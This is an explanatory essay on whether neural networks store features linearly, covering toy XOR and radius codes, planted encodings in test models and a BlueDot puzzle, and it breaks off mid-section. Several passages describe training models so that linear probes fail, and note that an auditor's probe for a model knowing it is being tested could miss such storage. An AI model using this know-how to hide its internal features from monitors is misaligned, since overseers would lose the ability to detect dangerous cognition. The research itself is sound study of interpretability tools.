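# Planted nonlinear encodings and the representations that training produces unaided

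## What it means for a network to store something linearly or nonlinearly

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network holds at each stage of its computation, in what form, and how the network uses it. A language model passes each token of text (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, and at every layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, often with thousands of entries. This vector encodes facts about the text, for instance that it is in French or mentions a Tuesday. Most tools for finding these facts look along straight lines in the space of activations, so they work well if the network stores information that way but may miss it otherwise.

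Some researchers test how badly linear tools can fail by building small models with a variable deliberately hidden in a form those tools cannot read. How much the results show about ordinary models depends on whether training produces such forms when nothing rewards them. Answering that requires care with the word "linear", which researchers use for at least three different properties.

### Activations, features and probes

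*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives suitable definitions. The activation is a function from texts to vectors of *d* numbers, where *d* is the number of neurons in the layer. A feature is a function from texts to single numbers, say 1 if the text is a question and 0 if it isn't. It depends only on the text, so it exists whether or not any network represents it. A probe is a function that estimates a feature from the activation. It recovers the feature on a set of texts if its estimate is within some small error on all of them.

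A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a yes/no feature, it then compares the total with a threshold, so in two dimensions the boundary between "yes" and "no" is a straight line. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network with a hidden layer, can have a curved boundary.

A direction is a fixed vector in activation space along which the network represents a feature's presence or strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote the activation as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where x₁, x₂, … are the features' strengths and W₁, W₂, … are their directions. The step from features to activation is linear, but the features themselves are almost certainly complicated, nonlinear functions of the text.

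A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use superposition, storing more features than they have dimensions along directions that are nearly perpendicular. Each active feature then interferes slightly with several others, but the interference stays small if only a few features are active on any one input. In a toy experiment, they gave a network five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important. When they were rarely active, it stored more than two, with some interference.

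The number of neurons a layer needs to store its features depends on the decoder. Suppose there are *m* features and at most *k* are active at once. If the decoder can be any algorithm, the number of neurons needed grows as *k* log(*m*/*k*), a classical result. Garg and colleagues proved that if the decoder must be a weighted sum, the number grows roughly with the square of *k* (their upper bound is of order *k*² log *m*, and their lower bound is smaller by a factor of about log *k*). So a layer could add in every feature along its own direction and still hold features that no weighted sum recovers accurately.

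Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find directions without knowing the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a two-layer network trained on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each number on the list. The training objective rewards close reconstruction and penalises the number or size of the nonzero entries. The method makes sense only if activations are sparse sums of directions, an assumption that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, lists among the method's limitations.

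The assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In a 2024 essay, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team separated two versions of it. The weak version is that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, and the strong version is that they represent all or the vast majority of them this way. One proposed safety strategy is to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe. Smith doubted that this is a good plan if the strong version is false.

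The weak version has plenty of support. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tabulate linear findings for sentiment, truthfulness, latitude and longitude, political leaning and many other features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, derived predictions from an exact statement of the hypothesis and tested them on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 directions, and about 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. One would expect this stability if there are real directions to find, but it is evidence only about the features that the autoencoders found, and the 70% figure would not change if the model stored other features in some other way.

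*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample to the strong version, the onion code, in small networks trained only to repeat sequences. Reviewing his essay later, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Lee and colleagues point out that the weak version is so loose that hardly any finding could refute it. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset.

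### Three meanings of "linear"

Even when all of those are fixed, people can disagree about whether a feature is linear, because they use "linear" to mean different properties. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses for a related reason. Most of the debate is about three properties.

A feature can be linear in the sense of being *one-dimensional*, meaning that its values lie along a single line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea that all features are linear in this sense, having found the days of the week arranged in a circle in language models. They accept that the circle is linear in another sense, because it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but they point out that this subspace has more than one dimension.

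Another is *additivity*, which means that features combine by vector addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector pointing the same way. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated one-dimensionality with additivity, and argued that additivity is much deeper. He thought most interpretability work could adapt with little change if features turn out to be multidimensional, but that researchers would have to reopen many questions if features don't add, starting with how to think about a network's weights.

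The remaining property is *readability*, which means that a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the feature. Olah suggested it as a possible extra criterion but wasn't confident that it belonged in the definition. Garg and colleagues treat it as a separate claim, which they call linear accessibility. Linear probes test this property, so it matters most for whether a tool misses a feature.

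### Four small codes

Two dimensions are enough to pull these properties apart.

Suppose a network uses a direction code that stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), an example adapted from Garg and colleagues. A text with cat at strength 3 and happy at strength 2 gets the activation 3·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (5, 2). A probe with weights (1, −1) returns 5 − 2 = 3, the strength of cat, and a probe with weights (0, 1) returns 2, the strength of happy. The probes recover both strengths exactly, even though the two storage directions aren't perpendicular and the weights that read "cat" don't point along the direction that stores it. If cat is either present or absent, one line separates the two cases perfectly.

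If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of cos(360°/7) ≈ 0.62, and the other four days have smaller ones. A line where the first coordinate is 0.8 therefore separates Monday from the other six days, and by symmetry a rotated line does the same for any other day. But no single direction separates all seven days in order. Along the first axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value.

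In an XOR code, the network stores the point (*ab*, *b*), where *a* is the feature of interest and *b* is another feature. Each feature is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The first coordinate equals *a* when *b* is +1 and −*a* when *b* is −1. The points for *a* = +1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for *a* = −1 are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so each class holds two opposite corners of a square. Suppose a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant *c* is positive on both *a* = +1 points. Adding the two totals cancels the weights and leaves 2*c*, so *c* is positive. If the same expression is negative on both *a* = −1 points, the same step makes *c* negative, a contradiction. Every line therefore gets at least one corner wrong, and the best line is 75% accurate. Multiplying the two coordinates gives *ab*·*b* = *a*, which is right every time.

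In this example of a radius code, one class lies at distance 1 from the centre and the other at distance 2. The classes are equally common and every angle is equally likely. The best linear rule uses a line that just touches the inner circle and classifies everything beyond it as "outer". This rule gets every inner point right, but on the outer circle it is right only within 60° of the perpendicular from the centre to the line, which is 120° out of 360°. Its accuracy is ½ · 1 + ½ · ⅓ = ⅔, and moving the line in or out lowers it. The rule "x² + y² is greater than 2.5" is 100% accurate.

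In both the XOR code and the radius code, the average activation of each class is exactly at the centre. Subtracting one class average from the other, which is about the simplest way to look for a feature's direction, therefore gives the zero vector.

| Code | One-dimensional | Additive | Readable by a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | yes | yes | yes |
| Circle of seven days | no | yes | yes, each day against the rest |
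| XOR | no | no | no (75%) |
| Radius | no | arguably | no (two thirds) |

The circle fails only on one-dimensionality. Each point on it is a vector that the network can add to other features, and a line can separate each day from the others. The XOR code fails on both additivity and readability. It isn't additive because moving *a* from −1 to +1 shifts the activation by (2, 0) when *b* is +1 and by (−2, 0) when *b* is −1, so no fixed vector represents *a*.

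The radius code is harder to classify. If the angle encodes the day and the radius encodes how strongly the text is about that day, the radius is the strength of a circular feature, and the code meets Olah's conditions of addition and scaling. But a weighted sum still scores only two thirds at reading that strength. This looks like a case that would fail his tentative readability criterion. He noted that well-separated one-dimensional features are automatically readable, but that readability might have to be a separate requirement for multidimensional ones.

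Readability also depends on how one scores the probe, so a poor linear score may come partly from the scoring method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which two features share a single dimension. Each is independently on (1) with probability *p* or off (0), and the network stores the first minus the second. The best weighted-sum estimate of the first feature explains half of its variance, however rare the features are. A decoder that also sets negative numbers to zero explains 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of it, or about 99% at *p* = 0.01. Judged by variance explained, the storage is nonlinear. With a threshold at ½, however, the linear probe is wrong only when both features are on, which happens once in 10,000 inputs at *p* = 0.01. Always answering "off" would be wrong once in 100.

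Apparent nonlinearity may also come from probing for the wrong feature. On the weekday circle, no straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days; the best line classifies five of the seven correctly. Lee and colleagues describe a real example from a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Colour is ownership with the sign flipped depending on whose turn it is, so if a network stores ownership along a direction, it stores colour in something like an XOR code.

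With many neurons, however, a weighted sum of activations can often read the XOR of two features. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that XOR readout directions are common in models, and analyzes a small network in which weighted sums recover both a feature and its XOR with another. The XOR readout needs weights as large as 40/3, compared with 4 for the feature alone, so a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights would tend to pick the feature alone.

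For a similar reason, a high linear score is weak evidence that a network's representation is organised around a feature. If the two coordinates of the radius code pass through enough random nonlinear units, some weighted sum of the outputs will come close to x² + y², even though only the probe has been trained. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) tested a version of this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, feeding two hidden variables through a fixed random map and then a small network. Once the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained. They also ran the test in reverse, measuring how much of the activations' variance the two variables explain. The variables explained about 20% in the untrained network and 99% in one trained with weight decay, a general penalty on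 large weights. However, a network that faithfully stored a variable along a curve would also score low on this reverse test.

### Planted codes and natural ones

A planted encoding is a form of storage that a model's builder imposed, either by setting weights by hand or by adding a term to the training objective. Unaided training is gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce error) on a task, with no term that rewards or penalises how the network stores a feature. The distinction is not entirely sharp. Training with weight decay still counts as unaided, because weight decay doesn't target any feature, but in the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, removing it lowered the backwards score of a 1,024-unit network from 99% to 78%.

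A researcher can plant any of the four codes above. Whether the planted code tells us about a natural one depends on how similar the two are, and they can be similar in four ways.

- **Geometry.** Do the activations have the same shape, such as rings at different radii or classes on opposite corners?
- **Pressure.** Did something like the same cause produce them? A builder's explicit reward for hiding a variable is a very different cause from, say, a shortage of neurons.
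- **Use.** Do later layers read the code and act on it? Researchers check this with a causal intervention: they change the activation in the way the claimed encoding prescribes and see whether the output changes to match. A planted code can pass every probe and still sit idle.
- **Difficulty.** Do tools find the two equally hard to detect? A radius code alone in a plane is trivial for a nonlinear probe. The same rings among thousands of other features may not be.

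A planted encoding can match one that training produces unaided in one respect but not in another. Geometry is probably the easiest to match, because the builder chooses it. Training pressure is the hardest, because planting an encoding requires a pressure that ordinary training lacks.

This distinction affects what an auditor can conclude from a negative result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour among the field's goals. Suppose an auditor trains a linear probe to find out whether a model represents the fact that it is being tested, and the probe scores near chance. Either the model has no such feature or it stores the feature in a form that the probe can't read. If unaided training almost never produces such forms, the score is fairly reassuring. If training does produce them under conditions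 that apply to the model, the auditor also needs nonlinear probes, which are harder to interpret. A flexible enough probe can compute the feature from other information in the activation, so its success doesn't show that the model had computed the feature.

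## How nonlinear encodings are planted in test models

To check an interpretability tool, researchers need a model whose inner workings they already know. The three main ways to get one are to set a network's weights directly from a program, to train a network to follow the same intermediate steps as a program, or to add a term to the training objective that acts on how the network stores a feature. These methods differ in how much of the encoding researchers choose.

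### Weights compiled from a program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short, human-readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. Some operations move information between positions in the text, as attention layers do, and others apply a function at each position, as feedforward layers do. The compiler computes the weights directly, without training.

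The compiler gives each variable in the program its own dimensions, perpendicular to those of all other variables, and reserves them throughout the network. A categorical variable gets one dimension per category, with a 1 for the current category and 0 for the rest (a one-hot code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension. For example, the compiled model for a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one marks whether the current token is an x, and one holds the running fraction.

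Tracr's default encoding is about the easiest for a linear tool to read. A probe with a single nonzero weight can read any category or number, and no two variables interfere. A person could write weights that store a variable as a radius, but Tracr doesn't do so by default. Lindner and colleagues advise treating a test on compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a technique, partly because nobody is likely to compile a full language model. A tool that fails on a compiled model has a serious problem, but a tool may pass only because the variables are so neatly separated.

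They also tried to make the models more compact, which changed one of the encodings. They froze the compiled weights and used gradient descent to learn a single projection that squeezed all the variables into fewer dimensions. The objective rewarded correct outputs and penalised differences between the compressed and original activations at each layer. The x-counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The projection mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables the task needs and dropped the inputs for irrelevant letters.

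In a model that sorts numbers, however, the compressed version reached nearly perfect accuracy while its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals (1 would mean the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable for each token's position in the sorted list, which the compiled model stored as a one-hot code and the compressed model seemed to store as a number along one dimension. Both forms are linear in some sense, but a threshold can separate third place from every other place only in the one-hot code, because along a single dimension third place sits between second and fourth. Gradient descent thus changed what a linear probe could read, even though the objective penalised departures from the original.

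### Training a network to match a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argued in *INTERPBENCH* that compiled transformers are too unlike trained ones for evaluating tools, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. So they kept the programs but trained the weights by gradient descent. Of the 86 small models in their benchmark, 85 are trained to implement Tracr programs. The other performs a language task called indirect object identification, which means, for example, continuing "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to" with "Ann".

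Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head or a feedforward layer. They train the network with interchange interventions, which run it on one input but replace one component's activations with those it had on another input. Training on correct answers alone would not be enough, because a network can reach the right output by a different method.

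For the x-counting program, the base input might be "a a x a" and the other input "x x a a". The final fraction on the base input is normally 1/4. If we replace the program's marks for which tokens are x with the marks from the other input, it becomes 1/2. The training procedure makes the same replacement in the network component that is supposed to hold those marks, and the loss grows with the difference between the network's output and the program's. The network can reach a low loss only if that component encodes the marks and later components use them as the program would.

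An earlier version of this method intervened only on components that had a role in the program. The other components could also contribute to the computation, and Gupta and colleagues found that many of these components did so in networks trained this way. Their "strict" version therefore also replaces the activations of components with no assigned role, and penalises the network if its output is no longer correct. A further term penalises errors made without intervention. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until each scored 100% on held-out inputs under both kinds of intervention.

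The resulting weights are more realistic mainly because they come from gradient descent. In the x-counting task, the weights of one layer are distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than the compiled weights are. The architecture is also less tailored to the program. It has up to four attention heads per layer, where compiled models usually have one or two, so some heads have no assigned function. Gupta and colleagues also ran an automatic circuit-finding method on compiled, benchmark and ordinarily trained models for 11 tasks, and disabled whatever the method judged irrelevant. The benchmark models' accuracy then tracked the ordinary models' accuracy more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. The benchmark models still differ from ordinary ones in having unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until the scores were perfect.

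This method fixes where a variable is stored but not how it is encoded, which is an important limitation for nonlinear encodings. The component that holds the x marks could store them along a direction or at different radii, and the loss would be the same as long as later components could read them. Gupta and colleagues list training at the level of subspaces as future work. They also left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because each model performs one small task and has too few features for a meaningful test. The benchmark can therefore be used to test whether a tool finds the right components, but not whether it works on a known nonlinear code.

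### Adding a term for the form of storage

The most direct way to plant a nonlinear encoding is to train the model on the usual task error plus a term that depends on its activations. This term might measure how far the activations are from a shape the builder chose. Or it might measure how well a linear probe reads the feature, so that training lowers the probe's score and pushes the network toward encoding the feature in some other form. Researchers often call a model deliberately trained to have a known property a *model organism*.

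This method lets the builder control only the part of the geometry that the extra term measures. If the term shapes two dimensions of a 64-dimensional layer, a linear copy of the feature may remain in the other 62. If later layers can use that copy, they don't need the planted shape at all. Both problems occurred in entries to a recent competition.

### The BlueDot puzzle

BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, held a competition in 2026 called *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. Entrants received a small text classifier and had to find the one feature that it did not store along a direction, then explain the feature's geometry and train a model with a stranger encoding of their own. BlueDot lists roughly 150 correct submissions.

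A frozen, pretrained language model turns each short text into 384 numbers. From these, a five-layer network predicts eight yes/no features: whether the text contains a number, is a question, has positive sentiment, or mentions a colour, food, country, person or body part. The layer studied has 64 neurons. Its activations have passed through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

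One solver trained a linear map to predict all eight features from that layer, repeating the training ten times. Its accuracy was about 0.97 to 1.00 on seven of them, but only about 0.445 on country. The full model predicts country with an accuracy of about 0.964 using only that layer's 64 numbers, so the layer must contain the information.

#### Distance from a centre

This solver next looked for the smallest space that contains the country information. A nonlinear probe restricted to seven neurons was 96.3% accurate, about the same as one that used all 64. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, showed no clear structure, because the other seven features also contribute to that variation. So the solver trained a probe that projects the 64 activations onto a few learned dimensions and predicts country from those alone. With two dimensions,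 the probe was 97.3% accurate.

In that plane, sentences that mention a country form four small groups near the centre, and the others lie farther out. The angle around the centre encodes the combination of food and sentiment. A probe that used only the angle classified food and sentiment with about 98% accuracy each, but country with 46%.

The solver tested whether the model uses this pattern by changing its activations. Moving a sentence's activation toward the centre, while leaving its angle and the other 62 dimensions alone, changed the model's answer from "no country" to "country" 82.1% of the time. Moving country sentences outward changed the answer 99.2% of the time. The model's other seven answers changed in about 1% of cases. When the solver instead gave every sentence the same position in the plane, country accuracy fell to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at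 most about two percentage points. This is good evidence that the network uses the plane and has no usable copy of the country information elsewhere in the layer.

#### XOR with food

Another solver first trained a separate linear probe at each layer. Accuracy for country was 0.99 one layer before the puzzle layer, 0.43 at the puzzle layer and 0.96 one layer after it. At the puzzle layer, the country and non-country sentences had the same average activation, and along one axis the country sentences sat between two groups of non-country sentences.

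This solver then compared country with non-country sentences separately for texts with and without food, which gave a direction for country within each group. The direction reversed between the groups. Projecting each activation onto this axis and multiplying by +1 for food and −1 for no food raised a linear probe's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.93. The solver concluded that the model stores country as an XOR with food.

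The XOR diagnosis concerns the activations, where the model stores whether a text mentions a country with a sign that depends on whether it mentions food. The two labels themselves are unrelated. A different solver's results are consistent with this. That solver tested XOR, AND and OR on the labels for all 21 pairs of the remaining features, and no combination matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time.

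#### Whether the two diagnoses agree

They do describe the same basic arrangement. Here is a simplified version with made-up positions along a single axis:

| Food | Country | Position on the axis | Position × sign of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 2 | 2 |
| yes | no | 4 | 4 |
| no | yes | −2 | 2 |
| no | no | −4 | 4 |

The sign of the position encodes food, and its distance from zero encodes country. Multiplying the position by the sign of food removes the minus signs, so the last column is the distance from zero, and a threshold at 3 separates the two country classes. On a single axis, undoing the XOR is the same operation as measuring the distance from zero.

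We can also derive the positions from the XOR code described earlier. Let *f* stand for food and *c* for country, each +1 for yes and −1 for no. The position is then 3*f* − *cf*, a weighted sum of the two coordinates (*cf*, *f*) of the XOR square. The four points on the axis are therefore the corners of the square, projected onto a slanted line and rescaled.

The solver who tested the logical combinations found the real version of this axis by fitting a quadratic boundary. One axis contributed most to the boundary, and its cosine similarity with the food direction was 0.87. The squared projection onto the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976. (AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) All four combinations of food and country were about equally common, with between 365 and 386 texts each, so the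 model wasn't relying on a correlation between them.

The description in terms of distance is more complete, however. A probe with two learned dimensions was 97.3% accurate, against 94.7% with one. More importantly, the model uses the second dimension. The solver who found the plane computed how the model's country output changes as each of the 64 activations changes. Across sentences, 97.3% of the variation in these sensitivities lay in two dimensions, where a code along a single axis would need only one. In the next layer, a set of neurons each respond once the activation passes some line in the plane. The lines face outward in different directions, so the sum of the responses is roughly the distance from the centre. The boundary is closer to an ellipse than a circle, and the activations sit in separate clumps instead of full rings. "A radius code at a few angles" therefore seems about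 right, and "XOR with food" describes how the code looks along its most important axis.

#### Why the linear probe scores below one half

As with the XOR square, a linear rule can be 75% accurate in the simplified table, for instance by predicting "country" whenever the position is above −3. The trained probes scored 43% to 44.5%, which is below the best a linear rule could do, because reversing the answers of a probe with 44.5% accuracy would give 55.5%.

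Linear probes are usually trained with logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so any point where its slope is zero is a minimum. At zero weights, the slope is proportional to the difference between the averages of the two classes. If the averages coincide, zero weights are already optimal and the best fit ignores the activations. In real data the averages differ slightly by chance, so the probe's weights mostly reflect noise. An encoding can therefore make this training fail just by matching the class averages, even when some linear boundary would separate the classes fairly well.

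### How BlueDot planted the feature

The competition page says that BlueDot trained a model to predict the eight features and that the model represents one of them differently, but BlueDot doesn't give the objective, code or any other account of the training. I am therefore inferring that the encoding was planted, though I think the inference is safe given the evidence below.

The strongest clue to how the encoding was planted is that the puzzle layer's ReLU deletes a linear copy of country. Just before the ReLU, a linear probe can still read country well. Almost all of the linear signal is in 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every sentence, and a probe on those neurons alone is 98.1% accurate. The ReLU sets those negative values to zero, but the distance-based code, which already exists before the ReLU, survives. It would be odd for a network to build a good linear copy, discard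 it, and rebuild it one layer later unless something in training penalised linear readability at exactly that layer. The solver who found this also suspected such a penalty.

The solver who fitted the quadratic boundary thought instead that the model had trained in the usual way and put two features on one axis to save space. This seems unlikely, because the layer has 64 neurons for eight features, and even the 11 neurons outside the group of 53 could give each feature its own direction. Another solver also trained networks on the same task without penalising linear readability, and linear probes read country from them with an AUC above 0.999.

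### Stranger encodings

For the final task, several solvers made the location or shape of the code more complicated.

In one model, three other features act as an address that determines which of eight neurons holds the answer for country. Two sentences that both mention a country may therefore store that fact in different neurons. This extends the XOR idea, with other features changing the location of the stored value instead of its sign. The model was 98.9% accurate on country, while a linear probe reached 63.6%. Rewriting the neurons at the correct address flipped the model's answer 94.5% of the time, but rewriting neurons at a wrong address also flipped it 28.7% of the time, so the network followed the scheme only approximately. A slightly more flexible probe, which could use products of pairs of neurons, was about 99% accurate.

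Another solver placed country on two nested spherical shells in three reserved dimensions, with country sentences on the inner shell, and also tried a tube around a helix. In an early version, distance from the centre predicted country with an AUC of 0.9998, but the model made almost no use of the planted shape. Switching the three coordinates from typical non-country to typical country values multiplied the model's odds of answering "country" by only about 1.02, and a linear probe on the whole layer still had an AUC of 0.9998. After the solver added separate pressure to use the shape and to remove linear copies, the same switch multiplied the odds by about 33, and the linear AUC fell to 0.62. Performance on the other features also fell somewhat, with the average AUC across all eight tasks dropping from about 0.997 to 0.967.

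The solver who fitted the quadratic boundary also tried penalising linear readability without specifying a shape. The network put the country sentences in two separate clumps with the other sentences in a band between them. This is the puzzle's arrangement with the classes swapped. It fits the suspicion that BlueDot used a similar penalty, but one run is weak evidence. When the solver also tried to impose a shape of two discs, the network produced a single cloud.

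The solver behind the XOR diagnosis stored sentiment in the *change* between two successive layers. In two reserved dimensions of that change, positive sentences lay on a ring and negative ones at its centre, so a linear probe restricted to those dimensions failed. But a linear probe could still read sentiment from the full 64-dimensional change and from the layers themselves. The solver then tried putting the ring in a layer shared with the other features. The ring formed, and distance from its centre predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy, but a linear probe on the full layer still reached 93%, despite strong training pressure to remove the linear copy.

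## Why training tends to store features along directions

When a BlueDot solver trained networks without penalising linear readability, the networks stored the country feature linearly. Much larger models show the same tendency. As evidence, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites the success of linear probes and sparse autoencoders, as well as steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

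However, these methods all look for directions, so they would tend to find linear features even if models stored many others in a different form. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, a 2023 forum post, lists this as the way its thesis could fail. A theory of why training produces directions would give us a reason to expect linear storage regardless of what these methods can find, and would also predict when features are stored in other ways.

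The post gives several informal reasons. Gradient descent may favour simple solutions, linear representations may generalise better, and the nonlinear functions in modern networks, such as ReLU, are close to linear. A commenter added that nonlinear readouts may amplify the interference that comes with superposition. Suppose the stored value is 4 and other features add 0.5. A linear readout is off by 0.5 whatever the stored value. A readout that squares the value returns 20.25 instead of 16, an error of 4.25, and this error grows with the stored value. The post's author replied that a network that only memorises its training data could fit curved boundaries precisely around the data points, so the argument mostly applies to networks that have to generalise.

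More formal explanations start from the transformer's architecture, from the training objective, or from the way representations change during training.

### What a linear interface requires

Each layer of a transformer reads a running vector, the *residual stream*, and adds its output to it. Some of the operations that read this vector are linear. An attention layer computes how much to take from each earlier position in the text, then multiplies what it takes by a fixed matrix. At the end of the network, another fixed matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

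Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear tools succeed because of these linear interfaces. They call a feature communicable if different contexts can share a value of it, and if some weighted sum of an interface's outputs depends only on that value in every context. Their theorem states that the information about such a feature lies in a subspace of activation space that is the same for all contexts. For example, "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille" should both have a component in the subspace for France.

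Let *h* be the activation, *W* the interface's matrix and *φ* the weights that read the feature from the interface's outputs. The readout is φᵀ*Wh*, which equals *w*·*h* with *w* = *W*ᵀφ, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is a weighted sum. If two contexts have the same value of the feature, they must give the same *w*·*h*, so their activations can differ only in ways perpendicular to *w*. The readout therefore uses only the activation's component along *w*, which depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on the context.

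The main objection to the theorem is that its definition of "communicable" already includes linear decodability. If some weighted sum reads the feature, it follows almost immediately that the feature has a component along the direction that sum reads. The theorem therefore assumes that the features a model uses are linearly decodable, when we wanted to know whether they have to be.

The theorem doesn't apply to *a* in the XOR code, which stores *a* as the point (*ab*, *b*), because no weighted sum recovers *a* and so *a* isn't communicable. But a transformer could easily use this code, because its feedforward layers (MLPs) apply a nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications. Two ReLU neurons are enough to recover *a* exactly. If the coordinates are *x* and *y*, one neuron can receive *x* − *y* and the other *y* − *x*. Their outputs add up to |*x* − *y*|, which is 0 at both corners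 where *a* is +1 and 2 at both corners where *a* is −1.

The attention layers wouldn't be an obstacle either, since linear maps can carry nonlinear codes from one place to another as well as linear ones. A fixed matrix moves the four corners of the square to four new points. Unless it flattens the square onto a line, the points keep their arrangement and a later feedforward layer can decode them.

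The architecture constrains how the last activation represents the next word. The model's log-odds of continuing with "king" instead of "queen" is the difference between two scores, each a weighted sum of the last activation's entries. If the model correctly predicts from the text which word comes next, a linear probe on the last activation can identify that word too. Earlier layers are not constrained this way. Saurez and colleagues accept part of this, noting that features acting through nonlinear gating, such as the computation of attention weights, may not have an invariant subspace. They also don't characterise when the subspace narrows to a single direction, so their theorem is compatible with features that fill a plane.

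The architecture also can't explain differences within one model. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues, listed by Lee and colleagues, examined two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. It found linear representations of relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not of rarer ones, such as a company and its CEO. Both kinds of relation pass through the same interfaces. The models may know the rarer facts less well, but either way something about training must matter.

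Saurez and colleagues also derived the prediction that if contexts share a subspace for France, the activation for the word "France" should indicate its direction. In the language model Llama 3 8B, they compared the vectors for class names with those for descriptions that avoid the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% of attention heads for cartoon characters, and up to 98% for animals. When the names were used as directions, with no training, the best single head correctly classified 83% of descriptions for five countries, but only 52% of sentences for six emotions.

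This is good evidence that contexts share directions for these classes, but the evidence would be the same if something other than the architecture caused the sharing. The model must also sometimes predict the names of these classes as the next word, and the constraint from the unembedding applies most directly to those predictions.

### Removing the linear readout

A more direct test is to change the architecture and see whether the linear structure disappears. Saurez and colleagues did this with division modulo 97. Dividing *a* by *b* modulo 97 means finding the whole number *c* from 0 to 96 for which *b* × *c* leaves remainder *a* when divided by 97. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves remainder 1.

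Transformers trained on modular arithmetic often learn to arrange the numbers in a circle, so that addition becomes rotation. Division can work the same way. Modulo 97, repeated multiplication by 5 produces all 96 nonzero remainders before it returns to the start, and dividing by a given number moves a fixed number of steps back around this cycle.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on the task with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. They also trained a linear probe on the activations that the MLP received, without letting the probe affect the model. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems and the probe about 20%. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so the probe picked up some information about the answer but missed most of it. The model's number embeddings looked scattered, with no circle. But with other random seeds, some models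 learned a circular solution, and the linear probe worked on those.

A task loss and a nonlinear output head were enough to produce activations that a linear probe mostly failed to read, even though nothing in the training rewarded the model for hiding the answer. However, some runs with the same head produced a linearly readable solution.

Alternatively, the activations may not have contained the answer yet. They may have held *a* and *b* in separate, linearly readable places, with the MLP head doing the division. The head would then be accurate and a linear probe for the answer would fail, even though the network had stored nothing nonlinearly. Training probes for *a* and *b* would help distinguish this case from a nonlinear code for the answer.

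The networks that the BlueDot solver trained without a penalty also had nonlinear layers after the layer of interest, but they still stored country linearly. One plausible reason for the difference is that country is a property of the input text, and the pretrained language model had probably already made it easy to read. The transformer had to compute the quotient itself.

### Next-token prediction and gradient descent

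An earlier explanation, and the one most often cited, is that training causes features to be stored along directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified form of next-token prediction. Tokens correspond one-to-one with combinations of values for a set of yes/no concepts, such as "royal" and "male". A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles "royal" but not "male", so the next word might be "king" or "queen".

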